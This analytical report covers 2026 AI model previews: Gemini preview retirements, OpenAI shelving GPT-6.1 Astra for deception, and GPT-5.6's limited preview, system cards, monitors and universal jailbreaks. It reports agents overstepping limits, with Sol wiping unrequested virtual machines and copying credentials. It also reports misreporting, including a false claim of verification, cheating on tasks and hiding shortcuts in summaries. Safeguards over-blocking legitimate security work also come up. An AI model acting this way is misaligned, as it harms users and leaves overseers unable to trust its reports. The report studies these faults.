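Small amounts of training belong in the first row because their effects are hard to predict. Each change in the GPT-4o update that made the model flattering had looked useful on its own. Changes to default settings matter too. Google warns customers moving from Gemini 3 Flash Preview to the stable Gemini 3.5 Flash that the default reasoning effort has dropped from high to medium. It also suggests instructions to add if the stable model becomes sycophantic, so feedback on the preview would be a poor guide to the stable model's personality.

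### The life of Gemini 3 Pro Preview

Google launched Gemini 3 Pro Preview on 18 November 2025 and shut it down in the Gemini API on 9 March 2026, less than 16 weeks later. It never became a stable model. Google replaced it with another preview, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, which it had released on 19 February. Gemini 3 Pro Image, a separate image generator, became stable in May 2026.

Google's release notes first mentioned the shutdown of Gemini 3 Pro Preview on 26 February, 11 days before it happened. In the discussion under Google's *Migrate from Gemini 3 Pro Preview to Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview*, a customer pointed out that Google had promised at least two weeks' notice and asked for a delay until 12 March. Google still shut the model down on 9 March, although Google Cloud kept it available until 26 March.

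Three extra days would not have helped much. A customer who followed Google's migration guide would have needed approval from security staff, new offline tests and perhaps a trial with real users. Some customers could not begin because 3.1 Pro kept returning unavailability errors. Others had tried it and thought it worse at fiction, humour or Japanese. People who post on a forum are self-selected, so these complaints show that some customers had come to depend on the old model, but not that most preferred it.

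In the same discussion, someone apparently on Google's staff told customers that requests to the old name would return an error after 9 March, but Google instead redirected those requests to Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. Other software can do the same. In *Remove deprecated Gemini 3 Pro Preview*, Feldman set up the code editor Zed to convert users' saved settings automatically.

An error stops the customer's product, while a redirect keeps it running on a model the customer may never have tested. For a casual chatbot, the redirect is usually better. A redirect is riskier for the customer in *Regarding the deprecation schedule for gemini-3.1-flash-lite-preview*, who used a preview as a strict criterion for decisions and feared that even minor changes could endanger the whole system. Google could let customers choose between an error and a redirect.

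Developers can't easily predict whether requests to a retired preview's name will fail or be redirected. When Vu_Thanh_Tung asked about this in *Gemini 3 Flash Preview support lifecycle*, a reply apparently from Google staff said that requests would fail and that only the "latest" alias redirects, although that was not what had happened with Gemini 3 Pro Preview.

### Previews that never end

Gemini 3.1 Pro has outlasted the model it replaced but has not become stable. In early December 2026, more than nine months after its release, it was the only one of ten models in Google's migration guide still marked "Preview". Google was already advising users to move to Gemini 4 models, so it may never promote 3.1 Pro to stable.

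One reason may be that Google expected to replace it sooner. *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (Shao, 2026) reports that the company's next Pro model, Gemini 3.5 Pro, was due in June 2026 but had not appeared by September. Shao cites a Wall Street Journal report that Google discarded internal candidates because they did not improve enough on its smaller Flash models. That is a sensible reason not to launch a model, but it left customers using a preview while they waited.

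Customers build on previews partly because they lack a good alternative. In *Clarification on Stable Replacement Models*, a business preparing for the retirement of two stable models found that the next generation was available only in preview. Another business reported in *Gemini-3.1-pro-preview started failing on April 15, 2026 with 503/504* that it had used Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview in production for about two months before requests began to hang for minutes and then fail.

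A developer benefits from keeping a model in preview indefinitely, because it can charge for the model and still keep the right to withdraw it at two weeks' notice. Google makes firmer commitments for stable models on Google Cloud, supporting them for production from the day of release and setting a retirement date only after the next stable version is out.

A model labelled "stable" in the Gemini API may be replaced within months. Google released Gemini 3.7 Flash as a stable model on 13 August 2026 and began sending all requests for it to Gemini 3.8 Flash on 8 October. The release notes contain no earlier warning, though Google may have emailed customers. Google will also redirect requests for Gemini 4 Argon, which became generally available on 13 October, from 15 December after two weeks' notice, according to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*. Both stable models will have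 had shorter lives in the API than Gemini 3 Pro Preview. Argon will remain available on Google Cloud until at least October 2027, so the service's terms are a better guide than the label for customers who need a fixed model.

A published end date would make previews fairer. If the developer needs longer, it can extend the date and explain what it still hopes to learn. Some models that people like would disappear as a result, but customers would know when to start looking for a replacement.

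### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra before its planned launch in October 2026. The company confirmed on 28 September that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond its instructions without checking back.

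*OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that these problems came up in internal testing and that OpenAI had expected the model to be much better at working without human help. Volunteers might have been poor judges of such a model. If it told them it had finished a job, many would have believed it, whereas staff running a test can check what it did. Users may also be pleased when a model gets the right result by taking an unauthorised shortcut.

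Stopping at this stage was also less disruptive than withdrawing a preview, because no customers had built products on the model. OpenAI had already introduced an even earlier check for GPT-6 Astra and similar models. Its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra describes an alignment evaluation that can block a model from internal use. Seven weeks after shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI published the system card for GPT-6.2. Jain's reported remarks don't include a numerical threshold for deception, so outsiders can't use them to check whether GPT-6.2 met the same standard.

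### Whether testers have ever stopped a preview

Testers' reports have changed previews. Microsoft limited the length of Bing's conversations after users published its hostile replies, but kept the preview open. Users' complaints also helped expose the flattery in a GPT-4o update. OpenAI withdrew that update, but had already released it to everyone as a finished version. Google shut down Gemini 3 Pro Preview even though testers were asking it to keep the model.

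In November 2022, Meta took down the public demo of Galactica, a model for scientific writing, within days of opening it, after users showed that it could produce convincing but false scientific text. This was close to withdrawing a preview, but Galactica was a research demo, not a step towards a finished product, and Meta left the model available to researchers.

There seems to be no documented case of a developer cancelling a commercial model's preview because of what its testers reported. Such cases may exist but not be public, since a developer can let a preview expire without giving a reason. A developer can also fix the fault and continue, which is usually the better outcome. Without a public example, it is hard to know whether any developer would give up a promising launch because its volunteer testers objected.

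## A preview from start to finish: GPT-5.6 in 2026

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 went from a limited preview to general availability in 13 days. OpenAI published one system card when the preview opened and another when it ended, so outsiders can see much of what changed in between. GPT-5.6 is a family of three models. Sol is the most capable, Terra costs half as much to use, and Luna is the fastest and cheapest.

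| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Before the preview | Some organisations take part in an alpha |
| 2 June | President Trump signs an executive order on government access to new models |
| 3 June | Four private red-teaming organisations begin testing the safeguards |
| 26 June | OpenAI opens the limited preview and publishes the first card |
| 7 July | OpenAI starts to widen the preview to partners around the world |
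| 9 July | General availability, with a second card |
| 6 August | ChatGPT gets newer versions of Sol and Luna, with their own card |

### The alpha and the partners

Little is public about the alpha that preceded the preview, apparently with the same models. OpenAI said on its help page for the preview that taking part in the alpha did not guarantee an organisation a place. A tester who reports a fault and then loses access can't check whether the developer fixed it, though OpenAI may have had good reasons to drop some of the alpha testers.

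The preview opened with about 20 partner organisations, all invited by OpenAI. They used the models through the API, the coding agent Codex, or both, and OpenAI approved access to each separately. Nobody could use GPT-5.6 in ChatGPT. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme gives vetted security specialists more freedom to use its models for defensive work, but membership did not include access to the preview.

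OpenAI did not publish a list of partners with either card. *GPT 5.6 release*, a personal blog post by ndurner, names three individuals who had access, including Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI. If the post is right, the testers included some very experienced users as well as companies.

Partners could put GPT-5.6 into products for their own customers only if their contracts with OpenAI allowed it. Some members of the public may therefore have used the model without knowing it, but outsiders can't tell how many.

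### Why the government asked for a limited preview

Under the executive order of 2 June, a developer can volunteer to give the US government access to a new model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it. The order gave officials until August to produce a framework for these reviews.

The government got an early look at GPT-5.6 and had a say in who got access next. OpenAI wrote in its announcement, *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), that it had shown officials its plans and the models' capabilities, and that they had asked it to begin with a small group. It described these partners as organisations "whose participation has been shared with the government". McNeal (2026) reports in *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns* that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, put it more strongly to staff, telling them that the government would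 be "approving access customer by customer". CP24's *OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 rollout after Trump administration request* (2026) also called the partners government-approved.

The difference matters because a company that needs approval for each tester gives up some of the control it would keep if it only sent officials a list. The end of the preview fits Altman's description better. The US Department of Commerce approved the wider release after further government testing, according to Politis' *OpenAI to Launch GPT-5.6 on Thursday After US-Requested Delay*, which relied on an Axios report with one unnamed source. The arrangement was voluntary, but it isn't clear what would have happened if OpenAI had refused.

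News reports gave security as the government's reason. ABC News' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026) linked the limits to a cybersecurity review. Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) reported that increasingly powerful models had led the administration to rethink its hands-off approach.

The concern was reasonable. Irregular, a security company that tested Sol for OpenAI, gave it 197 challenges that involved finding and exploiting unknown flaws in current products, and Sol solved 19. One flaw it found would let a malicious app read other apps' private data on a common mobile operating system. But Irregular reported that GPT-5.5, which the public could already use, had found the most severe flaws too. Holding back the newer model for two weeks could therefore prevent only part of the danger.

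OpenAI complied with the request but argued that such a process should not become "the long-term default", because it keeps the best tools from users, businesses, partners abroad and people who defend computer systems. Although OpenAI has an obvious commercial interest in releasing models quickly, its point about defenders is good, since even the specialists it had already vetted for cyber work did not automatically get access. But the 13-day delay did them little harm, and the case against the process would be much stronger if the delay had lasted months.

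OpenAI said it accepted the limits as a short-term step while it worked with the administration on the framework and on a repeatable process for later models. GPT-5.6 became generally available before the August deadline, so officials and the company had to improvise. Other models also began as limited releases in September, after the deadline, but that doesn't show whether their developers were following an agreed process or their own judgement.

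### Comparing the two system cards

OpenAI published the *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) on the first day of the preview. Publishing it then avoided an argument about whether a limited preview counts as deployment, and gave partners a detailed account of the risks before they started. OpenAI promised an updated card at general availability and published it on 9 July.

| Subject | Card of 26 June | Card of 9 July |
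|---|---|---|
| Main points | Five | Six, with a new one on stricter cyber safeguards |
| Disallowed content, health, factual errors and bias | Test results and forecasts | The same |
| Unauthorised actions by the coding agent | Higher rates than GPT-5.5, with three examples | The same |
| Biology and AI self-improvement | Test results | The same |
| Ability to carry out cyberattacks | OpenAI's and Irregular's tests | Adds tests by the UK AI Security Institute |
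| Sabotage and hidden reasoning | OpenAI's and Apollo Research's tests | Adds the institute's tests |
| Share of hard cyber cases that the monitor catches | 81.6% | 80.6% |
| Attempts to defeat the safeguards | Detailed results from an automated search | Adds the four red-teaming organisations and the institute |
| Verdict on the safeguards | Sufficient "for the preview period" | Sufficient for general availability |

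Most of the text is identical, and so are the models' scores. On a test based on clinicians' questions, for example, Sol scored 60.5 in both cards. AI models answer with some randomness, so rerunning all the tests would almost never give exactly the same results. OpenAI probably reprinted its June figures, which is reasonable if the models had not changed. It seems to have used the preview to work more on the safeguards around the models than on the models themselves.

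OpenAI's main point was now that it had taken "a more conservative approach" to attackers who adapt. It wrote that Sol's cyber safeguards block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of previous models. If the safeguards block a harmless request, the user can retry it on a less capable model in ChatGPT or Codex.

This figure compares Sol with older models, not with Sol during the preview, so it doesn't show how much OpenAI tightened the safeguards between the two cards. "Potentially harmful" may include a lot of legitimate work, because someone repairing a security flaw often asks the same questions as someone exploiting it. OpenAI doesn't say what share of the extra blocked requests were harmless.

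The monitor's scores barely changed. It consists of a fast program that picks out conversations about biology or cybersecurity and a slower one that decides whether to block the answer. On OpenAI's hard cyber cases, it caught 74.9% of dangerous prompts, up from 71.6%, and 79.8% of dangerous answers, down from 81.0%. Its results for biology stayed the same.

OpenAI also narrowed a claim about what the models can do. In the part of the June card on cyber safety training, it wrote that models were better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them "in real attacks". In July it wrote that they were better at this than at "reliably carrying out autonomous, end-to-end attacks against hardened targets", which doesn't rule out attacks on weakly defended targets. The change may be a correction, since OpenAI had already used wording similar to July's in its announcement on 26 June. The broader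 claim is still in the July card's introduction.

The UK institute's results support the narrower claim. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Sol reached the end in 7 of 10 attempts, compared with 2 of 10 for GPT-5.5. The institute concluded that Sol could attack at least small business networks with weak security, if someone first gave it access to the network and directed it to attack. Ten attempts is a small sample, and the simulated network was simpler than a real one.

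### Attacks on the safeguards

The most important addition in July concerned universal jailbreaks, methods of getting past a model's safeguards that work on many different forbidden requests. Both cards describe OpenAI's automated search for them, which used more than 700,000 hours of processor time. The best attack it found succeeded on 10% of a set of hacking tasks, but never succeeded after OpenAI improved the safeguards.

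In the July card, however, OpenAI reported that the UK institute had found universal jailbreaks for cyber requests in every round of its testing, often within hours. Some let the model carry out long tasks, such as finding flaws and building attacks, apparently without making it less capable. OpenAI worked to reproduce and fix each jailbreak, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones.

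This weakens one of OpenAI's arguments for the safeguards. The company reasons that a serious cyberattack takes dozens or hundreds of exchanges with the model, so an attacker who needs a new jailbreak for each exchange will make slow progress. A jailbreak that keeps working throughout a long task removes that obstacle. But the institute had far more help than a real attacker would get. It could read the exact policy and the monitor's reasoning, and it learned immediately when a classifier had flagged something. OpenAI also reviews suspicious accounts, which may stop an attacker after the first success.

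The four private organisations had similar access. They tested for more than a month, starting on 3 June, more than three weeks before the preview opened. OpenAI wrote that it had dealt with all their findings before launch. It doesn't date the institute's rounds, so it's unclear whether the company could have told the partners about those jailbreaks on 26 June.

### Whether partners' feedback changed anything

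OpenAI wanted to learn from the preview whether the safeguards stopped misuse and whether legitimate users could "still complete normal work reliably and efficiently". It expected partners' feedback to help it reduce unnecessary blocks and delays.

This was worth testing because GPT-5.6 had a new safeguard that was likely to interrupt people. While Sol or Terra writes an answer, small classifiers look for warning signs in the model's internal calculations. If they find any, the system stops sending text to the user while a separate check examines the content. The system then resumes the answer or blocks it. A false alarm by the classifiers delays the answer, and if the check is also wrong, the system blocks a harmless answer.

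In the July card, OpenAI attributes changes to the red-teaming organisations and the UK institute, but none to the preview's partners. It doesn't report how often partners ran into blocks or how many of those blocks were mistakes. The change it emphasises, stricter cyber safeguards, makes interruptions more likely, though the option to retry on a weaker model makes them less disruptive. Partners may have influenced that option or other details, but outsiders can't check because partners sent their comments privately through account representatives.

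OpenAI also doesn't report how the coding agent behaved for partners, who were well placed to find out. OpenAI warned in both cards that Sol was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what a user wanted, and gave the same three examples from inside the company. In one, a user had allowed Sol to delete three virtual machines. Sol couldn't find them, so it wiped three others without asking, possibly destroying unsaved work. In another, it claimed to have verified an equation when it hadn't. In the third, it copied login credentials between machines without permission.

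OpenAI stressed that such behaviour was rare and suspected that Sol's greater persistence partly caused it. METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do on their own, also caught Sol cheating on its software tasks unusually often, and so did not consider its estimate of the model's ability robust.

Companies with early access liked this persistence. In launch testimonials reproduced by EWM, the president of the code-editor company Cursor praised GPT-5.6 for "persistence, intelligence, and overall efficiency", and another tester called Sol the "most tenacious problem-solver" it had seen. Companies choose testimonials to sell a product, so these are weak evidence of what partners told OpenAI in private. But they show that a tester can value the same trait that causes a fault. When an agent works for days without giving up, the customer may not discover until much later that it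 took an unauthorized shortcut.

Sol also tends to hide such shortcuts. The UK institute gave it machine-learning tasks with impossibly high targets and found that it often omitted or played down its cheating in the summary for the user, even though its reasoning showed that it had recognized the shortcut as cheating. A partner that read only the summaries would have missed this. OpenAI could have learned more by asking partners for permission to search their agents' full records.

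### Business partners and ChatGPT's public

The partners could tell OpenAI a good deal about whether businesses could work normally through the API and Codex. Even there, 20 organisations is a small sample. If none of them had suffered a serious interruption, the rate among similar organisations could still have been as high as 14%, since

(1 − 0.14)²⁰ ≈ 0.05

The partners' use of the model could show very little about how it would work for the public in ChatGPT. The partners were not using ChatGPT, which has its own instructions, memory and menus, and they used the model for different things. A company that reviews code will rarely ask a chatbot about a rash or a divorce, and it has no reason to test the extra protections for users who seem to be under 18.

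OpenAI reported that on hard test prompts, Sol followed the company's rule against gratuitous gore 70.8% of the time, down from 80.0% for GPT-5.5, and Luna followed it only 58.5% of the time. A teenager writing horror stories might encounter this weakness on the first evening, but the twenty business partners in the preview could easily go two weeks without seeing it. OpenAI found the problem with prepared prompts and estimated the rates of other faults in ordinary chats by deployment simulation, so its evidence about the public came from these methods rather than from the preview.

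OpenAI also brought GPT-5.6 to ChatGPT in steps. Subscribers on the Plus plan and above got Sol on 9 July, according to Notebookcheck's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 is here* (2026). Everyday chats on the free plan moved to GPT-5.6 only on 6 August, nearly six weeks after the preview began, and they used a newer version than those released in July. The July versions stayed in Codex and in ChatGPT Work, a tool for longer tasks. Most ChatGPT users have therefore never had an everyday chat with the July versions or with anything the preview's partners tested.

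OpenAI also tested the newer August versions differently. It ran the safety tests in their card, *GPT-5.6* (2026), at the lowest reasoning setting because that covers "the vast majority of usage". A partner working on difficult code would often choose a higher setting.

### What came to light after launch

The August card contains the most useful safety findings from after the July launch. In deliberately difficult simulations of long conversations about self-harm, 9.9% of the new Sol's replies did not follow OpenAI's policy, three times the 3.3% for the model it was replacing. Sol also did worse on prompts about gore and sexual content, though OpenAI uses a further filter to keep graphic erotic material from users. But it made roughly 60% fewer factual errors.

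OpenAI released the update anyway. In online experiments, it had seen no increase in undesirable replies about self-harm, mental health or emotional reliance. It promised to watch the results after launch and investigate why the two kinds of test gave different results.

How reassuring this is depends on the size of the experiments, which OpenAI doesn't report. For the older GPT-5.4, the rate of unsafe help with self-harm was 3.7 in 100,000 replies. If the new model had tripled it to 11.1, an experiment with two equal groups would have needed

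n = 7.85 × (0.000037 + 0.000111) / 0.000074² ≈ 212,000 replies in each group

for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Replies to the same person tend to resemble one another, so the true requirement is higher. ChatGPT has so many users that a fraction of a percent of them could still supply enough conversations in a day. If OpenAI ran an experiment of that size and its detector worked well, a tripling in ordinary use is unlikely. A smaller rise could have gone unnoticed, and so could harm that builds up over months.

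OpenAI could not have answered this question in June, because it needed very large numbers of ordinary people talking to ChatGPT and the preview had none.

On 3 August, after the launch, OpenAI also added to the July card a description of tests with GPT-Red, a model it had trained to invent attacks, especially prompt injections. Revising a system card after launch lets the developer report new tests, though a customer who read this card only on launch day would have missed them.

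### Mythos Preview, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon

Three other limited releases in 2026 served mainly to restrict dangerous capabilities.

Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview to a limited group in April. Its ordinary customers used other models, such as Claude Fable 5. The restriction could only delay wider access to models this capable, because competitors were catching up. In June, OpenAI reported that Sol was competitive with Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws in a browser's software into working attacks, while writing about a third as much text. Two weeks later, anyone with a ChatGPT Plus subscription could use Sol, though its safeguards against requests for such attacks meant that subscribers did not get the full capability.

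OpenAI first released GPT-6 Astra on a limited basis in September. By November the model was an ordinary choice in the Codex menu, and OpenAI released its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, that month.

Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the clearest timetable, with a limited release on 30 September and general availability on 13 October. Its restricted stage lasted 13 days, the same as GPT-5.6's. This may be a coincidence, but it suggests that a limited preview can end within two weeks even when a developer is worried enough to restrict access. Two weeks is too short to learn much about faults that develop slowly.

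### What vetted testers can reveal

Vetted partners are good at finding problems that arise in demanding professional work. They can tell a developer that the API fails under heavy use, that a safeguard keeps interrupting a particular kind of debugging, or that the new model is worse at a task they have measured for years.

Preview participants' use of a model is poor evidence that its safeguards stop misuse, because a developer or government picks them partly for being unlikely to attack anyone. If 20 trustworthy companies make no harmful requests, the safeguards against such requests go untested, however long the preview lasts. For GPT-5.6, red-teamers and the UK institute tested the safeguards and found serious weaknesses.

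The partners' experience is also a poor guide to how often legitimate users will be blocked. A known customer with an account representative can explain what it is doing and get a mistaken block corrected. A student taking a security course has no such contact and may write vaguer requests, which are harder for a classifier to judge. Blocks that a partner considers a minor nuisance could make the model useless to that student.

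A developer could restrict what a preview model does instead of who can use it. It could invite a few thousand randomly chosen ChatGPT users to try the new model, send anything related to hacking or dangerous biology to an older one, and keep the full version for vetted partners. In July, OpenAI already had some of the means to do this, because it could detect such requests and let people retry them on weaker models. With this approach, OpenAI would have learned before the wider release how well GPT-5.6 worked for ordinary people with medical questions, homework and landlord disputes.

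However, this depends on the same safeguards that the UK institute kept defeating. One of several thousand strangers might find a universal jailbreak and share it. The danger would be smaller than at general availability, since the developer could watch a few thousand accounts closely and shut the test down. A government worried about cyberattacks might still refuse, and it would have a fair argument with jailbreaks appearing within hours. But two weeks after the preview of GPT-5.6 began, OpenAI opened Sol to ChatGPT subscribers on the Plus plan and above, with safeguards that the institute expected to defeat again.
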